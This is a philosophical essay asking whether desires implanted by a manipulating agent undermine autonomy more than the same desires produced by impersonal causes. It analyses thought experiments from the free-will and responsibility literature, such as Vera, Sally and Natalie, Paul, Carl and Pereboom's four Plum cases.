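# Does Influence Designed by Another Agent Undermine Autonomy More Than Impersonal Causes Do?

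## Why would it matter where a desire came from?

Personal autonomy means running one's own life by desires and values that count as one's own. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a desire someone's own, and part of the dispute is about where the desire came from. Most desires come from genes, upbringing and luck, but occasionally another person plants one on purpose. Many people think a planted desire threatens autonomy more than the same desire acquired by luck. A designed influence is a cause that another agent arranged in order to produce a desire, belief or choice. An impersonal cause is one that no agent arranged for that purpose, such as weather, illness or chance.

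Vera is forty, lives in a city, and wants to move to the country and live alone. She has thought about the money and the winters, she is glad to have the desire, and she can explain why a quiet life would suit her. We can keep all of this fixed and change only how she came to have the desire.

In one version, Vera inherited a solitary temperament, and crowds have tired her since she was small. In a second, she grew up in a region where people admire those who keep to themselves, and she came to admire them too. In a third, a stranger on a train described her own cottage without meaning to persuade anyone, and the idea stayed with Vera. In a fourth, a valve failed at a chemical works near Vera's flat, and the leaked compound permanently reduced her desire for company. In the last, a cousin who wants the flat has heard about the compound and stirs it into Vera's coffee so that she will want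 to leave.

By the time Vera is reading advertisements for cottages, the five versions of her want the same thing equally strongly and can think it over equally well. The neighbours and the stranger are people, but they count as impersonal causes only because none of them set out to give Vera this desire. The leak and the coffee are the most alike, because they involve the same dose of the same compound and differ only in the cousin's plan.

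### Three claims that cannot all be true

1. The cousin's plan undermines Vera's autonomy.
2. The temperament, the culture, the chance meeting and the leak do not.
3. If two people have the same desire and the same capacities, it makes no difference to their autonomy whether a designer or an impersonal cause produced the desire.

The third is the no-difference claim. Any two of the three are consistent, but together they rule out the remaining one. If designers make no difference and the coffee undermines Vera's autonomy, then so does the leak, and if the leak is harmless, so is the coffee. The conflict remains even if "undermines" means only "reduces somewhat", so pointing out that autonomy comes in degrees doesn't resolve it.

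The second claim looks safest for temperament and culture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025), any plausible account of basic autonomy must count as autonomous most adults who don't have debilitating pathologies or live under oppressive conditions. Most adults got their values from parents, neighbours and genes, so if every unchosen origin ruled out autonomy, almost nobody would be autonomous.

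Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, makes a stronger case for culture. To value friendship, a person needs the concept of friendship, a stable policy of pursuing it, and self-esteem that rises and falls with her success. Copp doubts that people would develop these things outside a society, so he considers living in one a precondition of autonomy, with some exceptions. He also discusses Mr Lonely, an adult who joins a religious cult and absorbs its values. If the members threaten to withdraw their acceptance unless he conforms, they manipulate him and his autonomy suffers. If the pressure is unintended and nobody notices it, Copp still thinks Mr Lonely is less than fully autonomous while the pressure lasts, because his critical faculties played no part in the change. If he foresees the change and decides, by his own values, to let it happen, his autonomy need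 not suffer. A child's case is different because upbringing creates an agent rather than overriding an existing one. Copp even allows that a robot might well be autonomous although its builders implanted its values before switching it on.

In these examples, having a designer and losing autonomy do not always go together. Mr Lonely loses some autonomy to the unwitting cult although no designer is present, and the robot has designers but no obvious loss of autonomy. A reader who accepts the second claim for temperament and culture may also hesitate to accept it for the leak. That hesitation matters because if the leak damages Vera's autonomy as badly as the coffee does, the damage comes from what the compound did to her, and the cousin's plan adds nothing.

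### Autonomy, responsibility and being wronged

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts of autonomy usually have two parts, competence and authenticity. Competence includes rational thought and self-control, while authenticity covers whatever makes a desire the person's own. Freedom is separate from autonomy and concerns whether someone can act on her desires. All five Veras are free to call an estate agent. Autonomy can also be local. A smoker may govern her life well in general but be helpless about cigarettes. The question about Vera is local because it concerns one desire.

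Some definitions of autonomy exclude manipulation from the start. The same entry opens by describing autonomy as living by motives that are one's own and "not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces", and Copp lists freedom from coercion and manipulation among autonomy's external conditions. If we use such a definition and class the coffee as manipulation, the first claim is true by definition, and we don't learn why it is true. It is better to say only that an autonomous person governs her life by desires and values that count as her own, and then to argue about whether the coffee stops Vera's desire from counting as hers.

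Moral responsibility differs from autonomy. A person is morally responsible for an action if it makes her a fitting target for responses such as praise, blame, gratitude or resentment. Fischer (2010), in *Responsibility and Autonomy*, argues that responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. For example, someone who resolves to stop at two drinks but weakly takes a third against her own judgment can deserve blame, yet it is doubtful that she is governing herself. Copp also thinks that weakness of will generally involves a failure of self-government. Fischer says autonomy further requires "listening to one's own voice", a metaphor he admits is hard to make precise. In *What Moral Responsibility is Not* (2021), he says autonomy requires a more robust identification with the sources of one's actions than responsibility does. He thinks philosophers have often conflated the two,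 and that this has harmed important debates.

Separating autonomy from responsibility affects what thought experiments about manipulation are evidence for. Philosophers use most of them to test whether the victim is responsible. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, report Fischer's 2017 suggestion that people's intuitions about a manipulated person track her autonomy, which responsibility does not require. If he is right, the cases are better evidence about autonomy than about responsibility. If autonomy requires responsibility, as Fischer holds, a victim who is not responsible is not autonomous either, but showing that she is responsible would not settle whether she is autonomous.

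The fact that someone has been wronged does not settle whether she has lost autonomy. Cyr's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* describes Beth, a talented student with hobbies and friends. Her professor fails to persuade her to study all the time, so he has neuroscientists secretly brainwash her. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons and stays home, which offends her friends. Cyr thinks Beth has clearly been wronged, but treats whether her friends may blame her as a further question. If the brainwashing had failed, the professor would still have done something wrong, but Beth would have kept running her life as before. Conversely, a storm wrongs nobody, even if its effects on a person's mind reduce her autonomy.

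### Looking back, or looking only at the present mind

On a historical account, autonomy depends partly on how a person acquired a desire. The rival approach considers only how the desire fits her present mind. In one well-known version, which Harry Frankfurt developed for acting freely and Gerald Dworkin for autonomy, the test is whether she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. Frankfurt accepts that origins do not matter on this view. The five Veras either all pass this test or all fail it, since their present minds are stipulated to be alike in every respect it examines. Anyone who takes the present-mind approach must therefore accept the no-difference claim and give up one of the other two.

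The usual complaint is that a person's approval of her desires also has a source. A manipulator who can install a desire may also be able to install contentment with it. Asking whether she approves of her approval raises the same problem again, which threatens a regress that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Some philosophers, including John Christman and Alfred Mele, stop the regress by adding a condition about history. Such a condition might require an agent to have a certain kind of history, or only to lack a certain kind, a distinction Mele (2025) draws for responsibility in *Moral Responsibility*. He tests the two options on imaginary agents who have just come into existence and have no history of action.

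Someone can hold that a desire's origins matter and still count the leak and the coffee as equally bad origins. To reject the no-difference claim, she also has to explain why a history that includes a planner is worse.

### Chuck, Sally, Natalie, Ernie and Bernie

Philosophers test answers to this question on a small set of cases, several of them Mele's. De Marco and Cyr (2024) bring together five of these cases in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*.

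In a thought experiment, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he tortured animals half-heartedly, and he freely set out to become wholehearted about it and succeeded. Today he has killed a homeless man. Sally went to bed one of the gentlest people on earth. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased her values and implanted Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour, which surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she acts on it. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally is not, though their relevant values are now much the same.

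Comparing Chuck with Sally can't show what a designer contributes, because their cases differ in too many ways. Chuck built his character over years, while strangers changed Sally's overnight. Natalie's case removes one of these differences, the designer. She was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house one night and changed her in much the same way, and she too kills her neighbour. Many people excuse Natalie as well.

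Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of the universe and its laws, and she assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Fischer's *The Zygote Argument remixed* quotes Mele's original text, in which Ernie at thirty is mentally healthy, self-controlled and a reliable deliberator. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people think Ernie is not responsible for what Diana created him to do, or is less responsible than Bernie.

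Leaving Chuck aside, the other four fill a grid.

| | Earlier values overwritten | No earlier values to overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone designed the result** | Sally | Ernie |
| **Nobody designed it** | Natalie | Bernie |

If the popular verdicts are right, and if they carry over to autonomy, no single factor in the grid explains them all. Overwriting explains the verdicts on Sally and Natalie but not Ernie, while the presence of a designer explains those on Sally and Ernie but not Natalie. Either factor might be enough, but the verdict on Ernie is the shakiest of the four, and Fischer rejects it. He begins with a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie despite using contraception, and he changes their intentions step by step. First they want a baby, then they want a particular sort of baby, and finally they choose when to conceive because they believe the timing will make their son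 perform a certain act at thirty. Fischer sees no change in Ernie's responsibility at any step, and he thinks replacing the couple with Diana changes nothing either. He concedes that a person who starts from Diana can reason in the opposite direction, and he calls the result a stalemate. His argument concerns responsibility, so even if it succeeds, Ernie's autonomy may still be in doubt.

The cases come from a debate about free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future, and compatibilists think people can be responsible for what they do even if determinism is true. The manipulation argument against compatibilism, as De Marco and Cyr outline it, has two premises: the manipulated person is not responsible, and she does not differ in any way relevant to responsibility from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. It follows that nobody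 in a deterministic world is responsible. Some compatibilists reply that the manipulated person is responsible, and others look for a relevant difference. Mele is agnostic about whether Ernie is responsible. Asking whether a designer matters only requires comparing the two members of each pair. Sally and Natalie can live in the same deterministic world, as can Ernie and Bernie, so determinism cannot explain why anyone would judge the members of a pair differently.

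Sally also lost her whole character overnight, a far more drastic change than a cousin could cause with a coffee cup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* contrasts the "global" manipulation of the free-will literature with ordinary manipulation, and notes that few people have explored the connection between them. A verdict on Sally's case may not apply to someone who acquired one new desire.

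Both the cousin's plan and the leak seem to bypass Vera's reason, giving her a desire without engaging her capacities to assess and reject it. But the plan differs from the leak in three ways that might matter. The cousin hides what she is doing. She also has a goal, and might increase the dose if Vera began to enjoy parties again, whereas a leak would not adjust to keep Vera away from them. And when Vera packs her boxes, she is carrying out someone else's will, which some philosophers regard as a loss of self-government in its own right. If none of these differences makes Vera less autonomous than the leak does, the difference people sense between the two cases may lie in the cousin's conduct rather than in Vera's autonomy.

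## What does it mean to bypass a person's reason?

The coffee changes what Vera wants without giving her a reason to want it. If the cousin had tried to persuade her instead, she might have talked about clean air and cheap houses, and Vera could have replied that she would miss her friends. With the chemical, Vera has no argument to answer. Many philosophers think such influence threatens autonomy because it bypasses the target's reason.

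Mele developed a version of this idea in a 1995 book, as part of an account of what it takes to possess a desire or value autonomously. Fischer, Michael McKenna, and Ishtiyaque Haji with Stefaan Cuypers have since built accounts on much the same capacities, which allow a person to critically assess her values, endorse them, and keep or change them in light of that assessment.

De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, illustrates the idea with two of Mele's characters. Pat was a mediocre father who felt guilty about it and spent years becoming a wonderful one. Paul was also a mediocre father, but he was content with his selfish values until scientists erased them one night and implanted many of Pat's. In the morning Paul is surprised to care so much about his daughter. He decides he must have tired of his selfish ways, wholeheartedly embraces his new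 values, and takes out a large loan to send her to college. Pat does the same for his own daughter. It seems that Pat decides freely and Paul does not, although they now reason equally well and approve equally of what they want. Paul's new values are also good ones, so horror at what he does can't explain why he seems unfree, as it might with Sally.

The size of Paul's change doesn't explain the verdict either. De Marco compares a drug that a court forces on an offender with a new teaching method that reforms him just as thoroughly by engaging his capacities for control over his mental life. Only the drug bypasses those capacities. De Marco and most of the later writers ask whether people like Paul act freely or responsibly, but Mele originally asked whether Paul's values are autonomously his, and that is the question relevant to Vera.

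### Four meanings of "bypassing"

The scientists obviously did not consult Paul's reason, but everyday influence is less clear-cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses tactics like these. A cinema flashes "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice. A surgeon who wants a patient to refuse an operation tells him that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive. A mother sighs down the phone that her son obviously has better things to do than visit. A teenager asks his father for a new phone for the ninth time that day. A job applicant wears a suit that he never otherwise wears. Which of these tactics bypass reason depends on what we take the phrase to mean.

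In the strictest sense, an influence bypasses reason only if deliberation plays no part in how it works. The flashed message qualifies, at least in the popular picture of subliminal advertising, which almost certainly exaggerates its power. The other four tactics don't, because the patient, the son, the father and the interviewer all still think about what to do. This sense correctly excludes the suit, but it also excludes guilt trips and nagging, which are standard examples of manipulation.

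In a looser sense, an influence bypasses a person's reason if it escapes conscious attention. The surgeon's influence then counts, since the patient hears the figure but does not notice how far the wording sways him. The suit may count too, if the interviewer doesn't realise how much it impresses her. But the son and the father know that someone is trying to influence them, so anyone who defines manipulation as hidden influence has trouble counting their cases as manipulation.

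Perhaps an influence bypasses reason when it introduces a non-rational factor into someone's deliberation. Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" fits this meaning. This definition covers the son's guilt, the surgeon's wording and the father's exhaustion. But it also covers the suit, because what someone wears on one day is poor evidence of what he is usually like, and graphic anti-smoking advertisements that give smokers no new information, which few people would call manipulative. One could reply that emotions are often part of reasoning well, and that a frightened smoker is responding to a real danger. But then we need to distinguish emotional appeals that respect reason from those that do not, and we hoped to use the idea of bypassing to draw much the same distinction.

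Jason Hanna instead suggests that at least some manipulation consists in intentionally using non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. On this view, the anti-smoking advertisement is harmless if it helps smokers give a real danger its proper weight. The mother manipulates her son if he ends up feeling guiltier than he has reason to, but perhaps not if he really has neglected her. The teenager's nagging counts as manipulation if it wears his father down into agreeing to something he still thinks is a bad idea. The surgeon's wording counts if it leads the patient to a choice that doesn't fit the patient's own priorities, and the flashed message counts if it sways people who have no good reason to buy a drink. The suit is a borderline case because it probably distorts the interviewer's judgment a little.

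This meaning handles everyday tactics better than the others, but it needs a standard for good deliberation. We might judge the son's thinking by his own beliefs, by his interests or by what he morally owes his mother, and these standards could give different answers. It also stretches the word "bypassing", because an influence can make someone's thinking worse without going around it. And Hanna's word "intentionally" can't explain why a designer would be worse for autonomy than an impersonal cause, since a bad night's sleep can make the father deliberate just as badly as nagging does.

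### Manipulating people with good reasons

Some manipulators depend on their targets' ability to reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes Jones, a candidate for US president who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones quotes Scripture at his public appearances, although he strongly doubts that God exists. The voters conclude that he is like them, so they vote for him. Gorin thinks Jones manipulates these voters, but Jones doesn't bypass their reason, because his plan would fail if they couldn't infer from the quotations that they have a reason to vote for him.

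One reply is that Jones subverts the voters' reason, since they would probably have chosen differently if they had known more about him. Gorin considers several versions of this reply. Subverting someone's reason might mean causing a state of mind, such as panic or a compulsion, that stops her reason from working properly. The surgeon's trick with the death rate doesn't fit that definition, because it exploits a bias the patient already had. Alternatively, subverting someone's reason might mean preventing it from serving her own aims. But a doctor could use the same trick to help a severely depressed patient, whose reasoning can't serve her aims, make the choice that fits her considered judgment.

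Gorin also imagines James, who stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to live. James gives him the strongest arguments for atheism he can find, intending Jacques to accept them and kill himself, and Jacques does both. James does not cloud his cousin's thinking or exploit a bias. Someone might still object that Jacques had no good reason to die, and that James took advantage of Jacques's mistake. Claudia Mills, for instance, describes manipulators as people who pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin answers that a manipulator who cares only about what works will use good reasons when they work better.

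He illustrates this with a man who plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, the man gives her sensible advice and sound arguments to win her trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. The friend had good reason to take the advice and to trust him. But if she later read his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along.

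Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", meaning that the manipulator does not choose his methods for the reasons that would justify them. In an earlier working draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, he compares manipulation with honest persuasion. An honest speaker who notices halfway through that her argument is unsound will normally stop, even if her listener is going along with it, because she wants him to be convinced for the right reasons. The man with the lie would carry on. The account is harder to apply to a doctor who frames a statistic to get a patient to accept treatment she needs, because the doctor would give up the plan if the treatment turned out to be useless. Gorin answers that the doctor still chooses the wording purely for its effect.

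This may be a good account of manipulation, but it does not show that the target loses autonomy. If an honest friend had given the woman the same advice in the same words, she would have assessed it the same way and acted for the same reasons. In the draft, Gorin accepts that manipulation and autonomy can go together and says that Jacques kills himself autonomously. He also doubts that a plausible historical account of autonomy can avoid this conclusion. Christman's account, for example, requires that a person did not resist the development of a desire, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it, and that nothing inhibited her self-reflection. James's arguments pass that test, unlike brainwashing, and if anything they make Jacques reflect more.

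Jones's voters may still govern their lives less well than they would if he were candid, because they hold a false belief about him that affects their choice. But a newspaper's honest mistake could give them the same false belief. So even if the belief reduces their autonomy, the loss need not be due to bypassing or to Jones's motives.

### Carl's snacks

Manipulators don't always bypass a person's reason, and influence that does so can leave autonomy intact. Gorin mentions someone who puts on upbeat music because it amuses him to see a friend tap his foot. The friend's reason plays no part in the tapping, but it would be odd to say that the music undermines his autonomy.

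Mele makes the same point about a desire with his example of Carl, who has promised himself not to snack for six months. Every day Carl has a few medium-strength urges to snack, and although he can always resist, he sometimes gives in. In the example, a manipulator also uses subliminal messages to induce an urge about once a day, at a moment when Carl would not otherwise have felt one. In De Marco and Cyr's version, Carl gives in to about 5% of these induced urges, or roughly nine extra snacks in six months. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for a snack depends on whether the urge arose normally or came from the manipulator.

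His verdict seems to apply to autonomy too. Carl already governs himself imperfectly, because he breaks his own commitment when he gives in to a natural urge. If he gives in to an induced urge of the same strength, the lapse is no worse. The manipulator gives Carl more opportunities to fail, just as a new bakery next door would.

According to De Marco, Mele and his successors all deny that bypassing a person's reason is enough to make her action unfree when she neither consented to nor arranged the bypassing, though critics have sometimes read them as saying it is. One of their reasons is that everyday influences may bypass our reason so often that too few of our actions would be free if bypassing were enough. McKenna points out that bad digestion or a spike in blood sugar can slightly alter how a person deliberates, and he sees no reason to think she loses control if everything else is working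 normally. Bypassing theorists therefore add that the change must be significant to make an action unfree.

Fischer, McKenna and Haji all think that the significance of the change matters, but Fischer and McKenna measure it differently. Fischer asks whether the change makes the person act from a different kind of process than any she has previously taken responsibility for. McKenna asks whether the new attitude is "unsheddable", meaning that in ordinary deliberation the person can't get rid of it or weaken it before she acts.

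Mele's most recent condition describes only drastic changes. As De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, sets it out, a person is not directly responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. For years, his values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. He was responsible for having values like that.
3. Shortly before the action, bypassing that he neither agreed to nor was responsible for changed his values so abruptly and drastically that the action came to attract him.
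4. Either he now cannot do otherwise because the right choice seems so clear to him, or he can do otherwise only because of other values that the bypassing produced.

All four are true of Paul, but not all are true of Carl, who wanted snacks long before the manipulator arrived. Probably not all are true of Vera either, unless her old character ruled out even a wish to live alone in a cottage. But Mele does not claim that his condition covers every way of losing responsibility, so Vera's desire might still not be her own.

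De Marco suggests thinking of a change's significance as its breadth and depth. We can ask how many attitudes changed and by how much, how central they are to the person, and how easily she can resist or revise them. A change can be large by some of these measures and small by others. The compound weakens only one of Vera's desires, but it does so permanently, and how much someone wants company affects most of her life. Nobody has found a natural threshold for significance. De Marco thinks responsibility might simply decrease as the change gets larger, and autonomy could work the same way.

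Small changes can also accumulate. De Marco imagines a manipulator who nudges a man named Plum very slightly throughout his life, until Plum decides to kill someone. No single nudge compels Plum, and he remains in control of each choice he makes. De Marco is unsure what people will think about this case, but he thinks it would be different if Plum had no opportunity to shed the new attitudes, learn to resist them or fit them into the rest of his values.

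### A fair chance to reject the desire

The opportunity to reject a desire is important, but it is hard to define. Fischer says a person needs a "reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter a new attitude through her character and practical reasoning. Paul seems to have had an opportunity of some kind, since he reflected on his new values before taking out the loan. De Marco thinks the trouble is that other implanted values guided his reflection throughout.

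De Marco contrasts Paul with Judith. Manipulators give Judith a very strong desire to punch her friend Jane but leave the rest of her mind alone, so she can judge the desire by her old values. If she decides she doesn't want to change it much, De Marco thinks she can act on it freely. If she rejects it, she does not act on it freely until she has had a chance to get rid of it or learn to resist it reliably.

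Paul has no untouched values about fatherhood to consult, and De Marco says nobody has fully explained how someone like him could regain his freedom. Mele describes one way it might happen. Suppose Paul had always valued his own happiness most, and the scientists left that value alone. Over the following year, he discovers that nothing makes him happier than his children's welfare. He can then embrace his new values because of something he cared about before the scientists changed him.

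Vera's case falls between Judith's and Paul's. The compound did not change her views about money or hard winters, so she can use them to assess her plan. But if a quiet life appeals to her only because company has become tiresome, her approval depends on the change she is trying to assess. Her desire would more plausibly be her own if moving also served something she already wanted, such as time to paint.

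A defensible criterion would therefore consider both how a desire arose and what happened afterward. On this criterion, a desire is not yet a person's own if three conditions all hold. First, it came from an influence that bypassed her capacities and that she neither arranged nor agreed to. Second, the change was significant. Third, she has not had a fair chance to judge the desire by values from another source and to revise or resist it if she rejects it. "Significant" and "fair" are vague, so there will be borderline cases and partial losses of autonomy. Carl keeps his autonomy on this criterion, and Paul lacks it with respect to his new values on the first morning. Vera lacks it at least until she has had time to test her new desire against her old values. The same is true whether the compound came from her cousin or from the chemical works, because the criterion does not depend on anyone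 having planned the change.

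## Don't genes, storms and hormones bypass reason too?

If the leak harms Vera's autonomy as much as the coffee does, bypassing reason can't be what makes a designer's influence worse than an accident. Natural processes also constantly change what people want without involving their reasoning. A hungry man wants lunch whether or not he sees the point of eating. Toddlers don't become shy because someone persuaded them. Puberty brings desires that many nine-year-olds would find disgusting, and children can't choose not to develop them.

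Medical treatments can also change what people want. In 2005, M. Leann Dodd and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic described eleven people with Parkinson's disease who became compulsive gamblers while taking drugs that imitate dopamine. Most of those the doctors could follow up stopped gambling after they came off the drug or took less of it. In 2014, Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys described a Dutch patient who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months later he happened to hear Johnny Cash on the radio, and soon he listened to nothing else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to listening to the Rolling Stones. His doctors implanted the stimulator deliberately, but nobody intended it to make him like Johnny Cash, so his new taste had an impersonal cause.

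The gamblers may have lost some self-control as well as gained a desire, so it is hard to tell which change harmed their autonomy. The music lover seems to have kept his self-control, and it would be odd to say he governs his life less well because he prefers a different singer. But if the stimulation had reversed all his values overnight, his case would look a lot like Natalie's.

### Nobody chooses their first values

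A more general version of the objection doesn't rely on unusual patients. Suppose a value is a person's own only if she has assessed and accepted it. She presumably has to assess it by other values, which must themselves have been assessed and accepted. Nobody has completed this series, because a child gets her earliest values from her genes and the adults around her before she has any values to judge them by.

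Cyr (2018) similarly argues in *Carving a Life from Legacy* that if anyone ever acts freely, her first free act comes from a character she had no control over. If every free act required earlier control over what she is like when she acts, she would have to have exercised that control freely too, which would require still earlier control, and so on back past her birth.

He illustrates this with Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Doctors repair Mark's damaged brain with an artificial network modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he loves all the music he hears and finds everyone beautiful, so he uses software to adjust his tastes. He also uses it to fall in love with a customer at the bookshop where he works. She leaves him when she learns the truth, because she doesn't want a relationship with 4,000 dead men. Mark later reflects that his parents and millions of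 ancestors were already in his head, and he wonders what difference 4,000 more could make.

Cyr thinks that once we accept this about ourselves, we should accept that someone like Sally can act freely after the psychologists have changed her. He allows that she is less free than an ordinary adult, just as a novice tennis player has less control over her serve than an expert.

The regress is a good argument against requiring people to have assessed all their values, but a weaker one for Sally's freedom. A small child and Sally both act from characters they did not control, but the child had no earlier values for anyone to erase. A rule that covers only changes to someone who already has values avoids the regress. The criterion that Paul fails on his first morning needs the same restriction, because it requires a chance to judge a new desire by values from another source, and a two-year-old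 has no values from another source.

### Frankfurt and the origin of a choice

Frankfurt avoids the regress by denying that origins matter. In a 1988 passage that De Marco and Cyr quote, he considers people who choose something to gain a benefit or escape an injury. He says that the autonomy and freedom of their choices "do not depend on the origin of the conditions" that lead to them. In a later reply to Fischer, which Cyr quotes, he applies the idea to manipulation. If a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, Frankfurt holds that person responsible for what she then chooses, and he considers it irrelevant whether natural forces or human designs produced the change.

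Frankfurt therefore accepts the no-difference claim and gives up the claim that the cousin's plan undermines Vera's autonomy. On his view, Natalie and Sally are both responsible for their killings if they can still reflect on their desires and endorse them. This position is simple and consistent, but many people find it hard to believe about Sally, who was still gentle the evening before she killed.

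This is easier to accept if we say that Sally is responsible for less. According to De Marco and Cyr, McKenna argued in 2004 that someone like Sally is just as responsible for her new behaviour as a similar person whom nobody manipulated. But the other person may also be responsible for having become the sort of person who behaves that way, and Sally isn't. Applied to autonomy, this means that Sally governs her actions on Tuesday but had no part in shaping the character behind them. The same is true of Natalie, so the psychologists' involvement still makes no difference to autonomy.

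### Pereboom's four cases, forwards and backwards

Derk Pereboom also accepts the no-difference claim, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He uses four stories about Professor Plum, who kills a Ms White for selfish reasons. McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* summarises them:

- **Remote-controlled Plum:** neuroscientists produce his mental states moment by moment with something like radio signals.
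- **Programmed Plum:** neuroscientists built him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they can't control him directly afterwards.
- **Strictly raised Plum:** his family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist.
- **Ordinary Plum:** he had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world.

In every story, Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists set for responsibility. He has no irresistible desires, he endorses his motives, he responds sensibly to reasons, and he can regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. Pereboom expects us to agree that the remote-controlled Plum is not responsible. He then argues that no two neighbouring stories differ in a way that matters, so the ordinary Plum is not responsible either. On his view, the neuroscientists help us notice causes we usually overlook, but Plum's lack of responsibility doesn't depend on them.

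McKenna takes the stories in reverse, starting with the ordinary Plum, who can feel remorse, pride and resentment and who grew up morally as most people do. Someone who is undecided about determinism should not assume that this Plum is not responsible. If neighbouring stories really are alike, she should be unsure about the remote-controlled Plum too. This does not prove that he is responsible, but McKenna thinks doubt is enough, because Pereboom's argument needs us to be confident that he isn't.

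Pereboom replies that an open-minded person should also be willing to learn from a clearer example. The remote-controlled Plum might be one, and if so, she should change her mind about the ordinary Plum. McKenna concedes that the remote-controlled case is some evidence but denies that it settles the matter. He thinks people's intuitions about responsibility, formed in ordinary life, may be unreliable in such an extreme setting. He also points to real cases, several from Nomy Arpaly. Religious conversion, the birth of a child or a fall in hormone levels can change what someone cares about, sometimes without her foreseeing or controlling the change, and we usually still treat her as responsible.

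McKenna's most detailed example is Ann, who as a child watched a parent die slowly during an early, brutal form of chemotherapy. She came to believe that life is short and that she should not waste it. Ann regards this history as a source of her autonomy rather than an obstacle to it. Pereboom admits that most people would consider her responsible for what she does with her values, and he counts this against his position, though he can still celebrate how she lives.

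Ann's case strongly supports the view that unchosen influences can leave a person autonomous. It is less useful for judging Natalie's, because Ann was a child when her parent died and had few settled values to replace. New parents and converts are closer to Natalie, but Mele objects that if they remain free after such changes, they were able to accept or reject them. McKenna answers that some of them weren't, and that we hold them responsible anyway. Even so, a woman who unexpectedly adores her baby usually keeps her friends, her politics and her sense of right and wrong. If she woke up with none of them, we might be less sure that she was autonomous.

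Pereboom's conclusion is also narrow. He denies only that people deserve blame simply for having acted as they did, apart from any good that blaming them might do. Someone could agree with him and still think Ann governs her own life. But if autonomy requires this kind of responsibility, nobody in a deterministic world is autonomous. We then lose the ordinary distinction between people who run their own lives and people who don't, and can't say what Sally had on Monday that she lacked on Tuesday.

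Determinism does not seem to explain what is wrong in Sally's case anyway. De Marco and Cyr adapt a case of Mele's about Paru, a gentle woman who dislikes her twin neighbours. Manipulators change her values much as the psychologists changed Sally's, but Paru lives in a world where the past does not fix what happens next. Until the last moment, she might kill one twin, kill the other or pass out. If she kills one of them, many people would still excuse her. This may be because something more specific than determinism has gone wrong. A sceptic could instead take it as evidence that nobody is responsible whether or not determinism is true, but that explanation is no more natural than the first.

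Philosophers are still proposing ways to distinguish manipulation from ordinary causation. In *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, Turyn (2026) argues that the neuroscientists mask Plum's rational abilities, so that he still has them but can't show them as he otherwise would. This may distinguish the remote-controlled Plum from the ordinary one. But masking doesn't obviously require a person. Packing foam masks the fragility of a glass, and a fever might mask someone's good judgment.

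### Sudden changes to a settled character

Mele's more specific condition for losing responsibility covers sudden, drastic changes to values that a person has held for years. De Marco notes that Mele intends it to apply whether or not there is a manipulator, so it excuses Natalie for the same reason as Sally. Most bypassing theorists are happy with this result. If a brain injury can damage someone's autonomy, it is not very surprising that a storm can too.

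The condition also doesn't apply to most of the causes that made the objection look threatening. Genes and early upbringing don't reverse a settled character, because there isn't one yet. Hunger passes, and a hungry man can still decide to wait. Puberty is a harder case because it transforms someone who already has likes, dislikes and some ability to reason. But it takes years, so a teenager has time to work out which new desires she wants to act on and how they fit with her other concerns. If it happened overnight, her situation might be quite like Natalie's.

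So a bypassing theorist can say that the storm undermines autonomy without saying the same about childhood. We would then have to give up part of the claim that impersonal causes are harmless, although we could keep it for Vera's temperament and her culture. I don't think this conflicts much with how we ordinarily think about illness, where a cause can be bad without anyone planning it.

### A machine that nobody controls

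Other philosophers prefer to deny that Natalie loses anything. On manipulator-focused views, Sally is not responsible, or not fully responsible, because of her relation to another agent. Critics often test these views with cases like Natalie's, which involve no other agent. Liu (2022) argues in *Manipulation and Machine Induction* that such cases actually favour them.

In Liu's example, which De Marco quotes, Plum grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that no one designed or controls. The signals shape his character, his values and how he reasons. By chance, he ends up thinking like an ordinary person, and then he kills White. Liu sees no relevant difference between this Plum and anyone else in a deterministic world, whose character also comes from causes that nobody planned. He concludes that Plum is responsible and that manipulator-focused views therefore give the right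 answer.

Liu then presents bypassing theorists with a dilemma. If they say the signals take away Plum's responsibility, they must say the same about the ordinary causes of everyone's character, and so abandon compatibilism. If they say Plum is responsible, we can put a manipulator in charge of the machine without changing the signals. They would then have to hold the manipulated Plum responsible too, which they wanted to avoid.

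De Marco replies that the two halves of the dilemma rely on different versions of the story. In the first, the signals suddenly reverse Plum's values, so that he is drawn to a killing he could never have wanted before. A bypassing theorist can excuse this Plum without excusing everyone, because ordinary causes rarely do anything like that to people. Determinism doesn't prevent people from having or using the capacity to assess their values.

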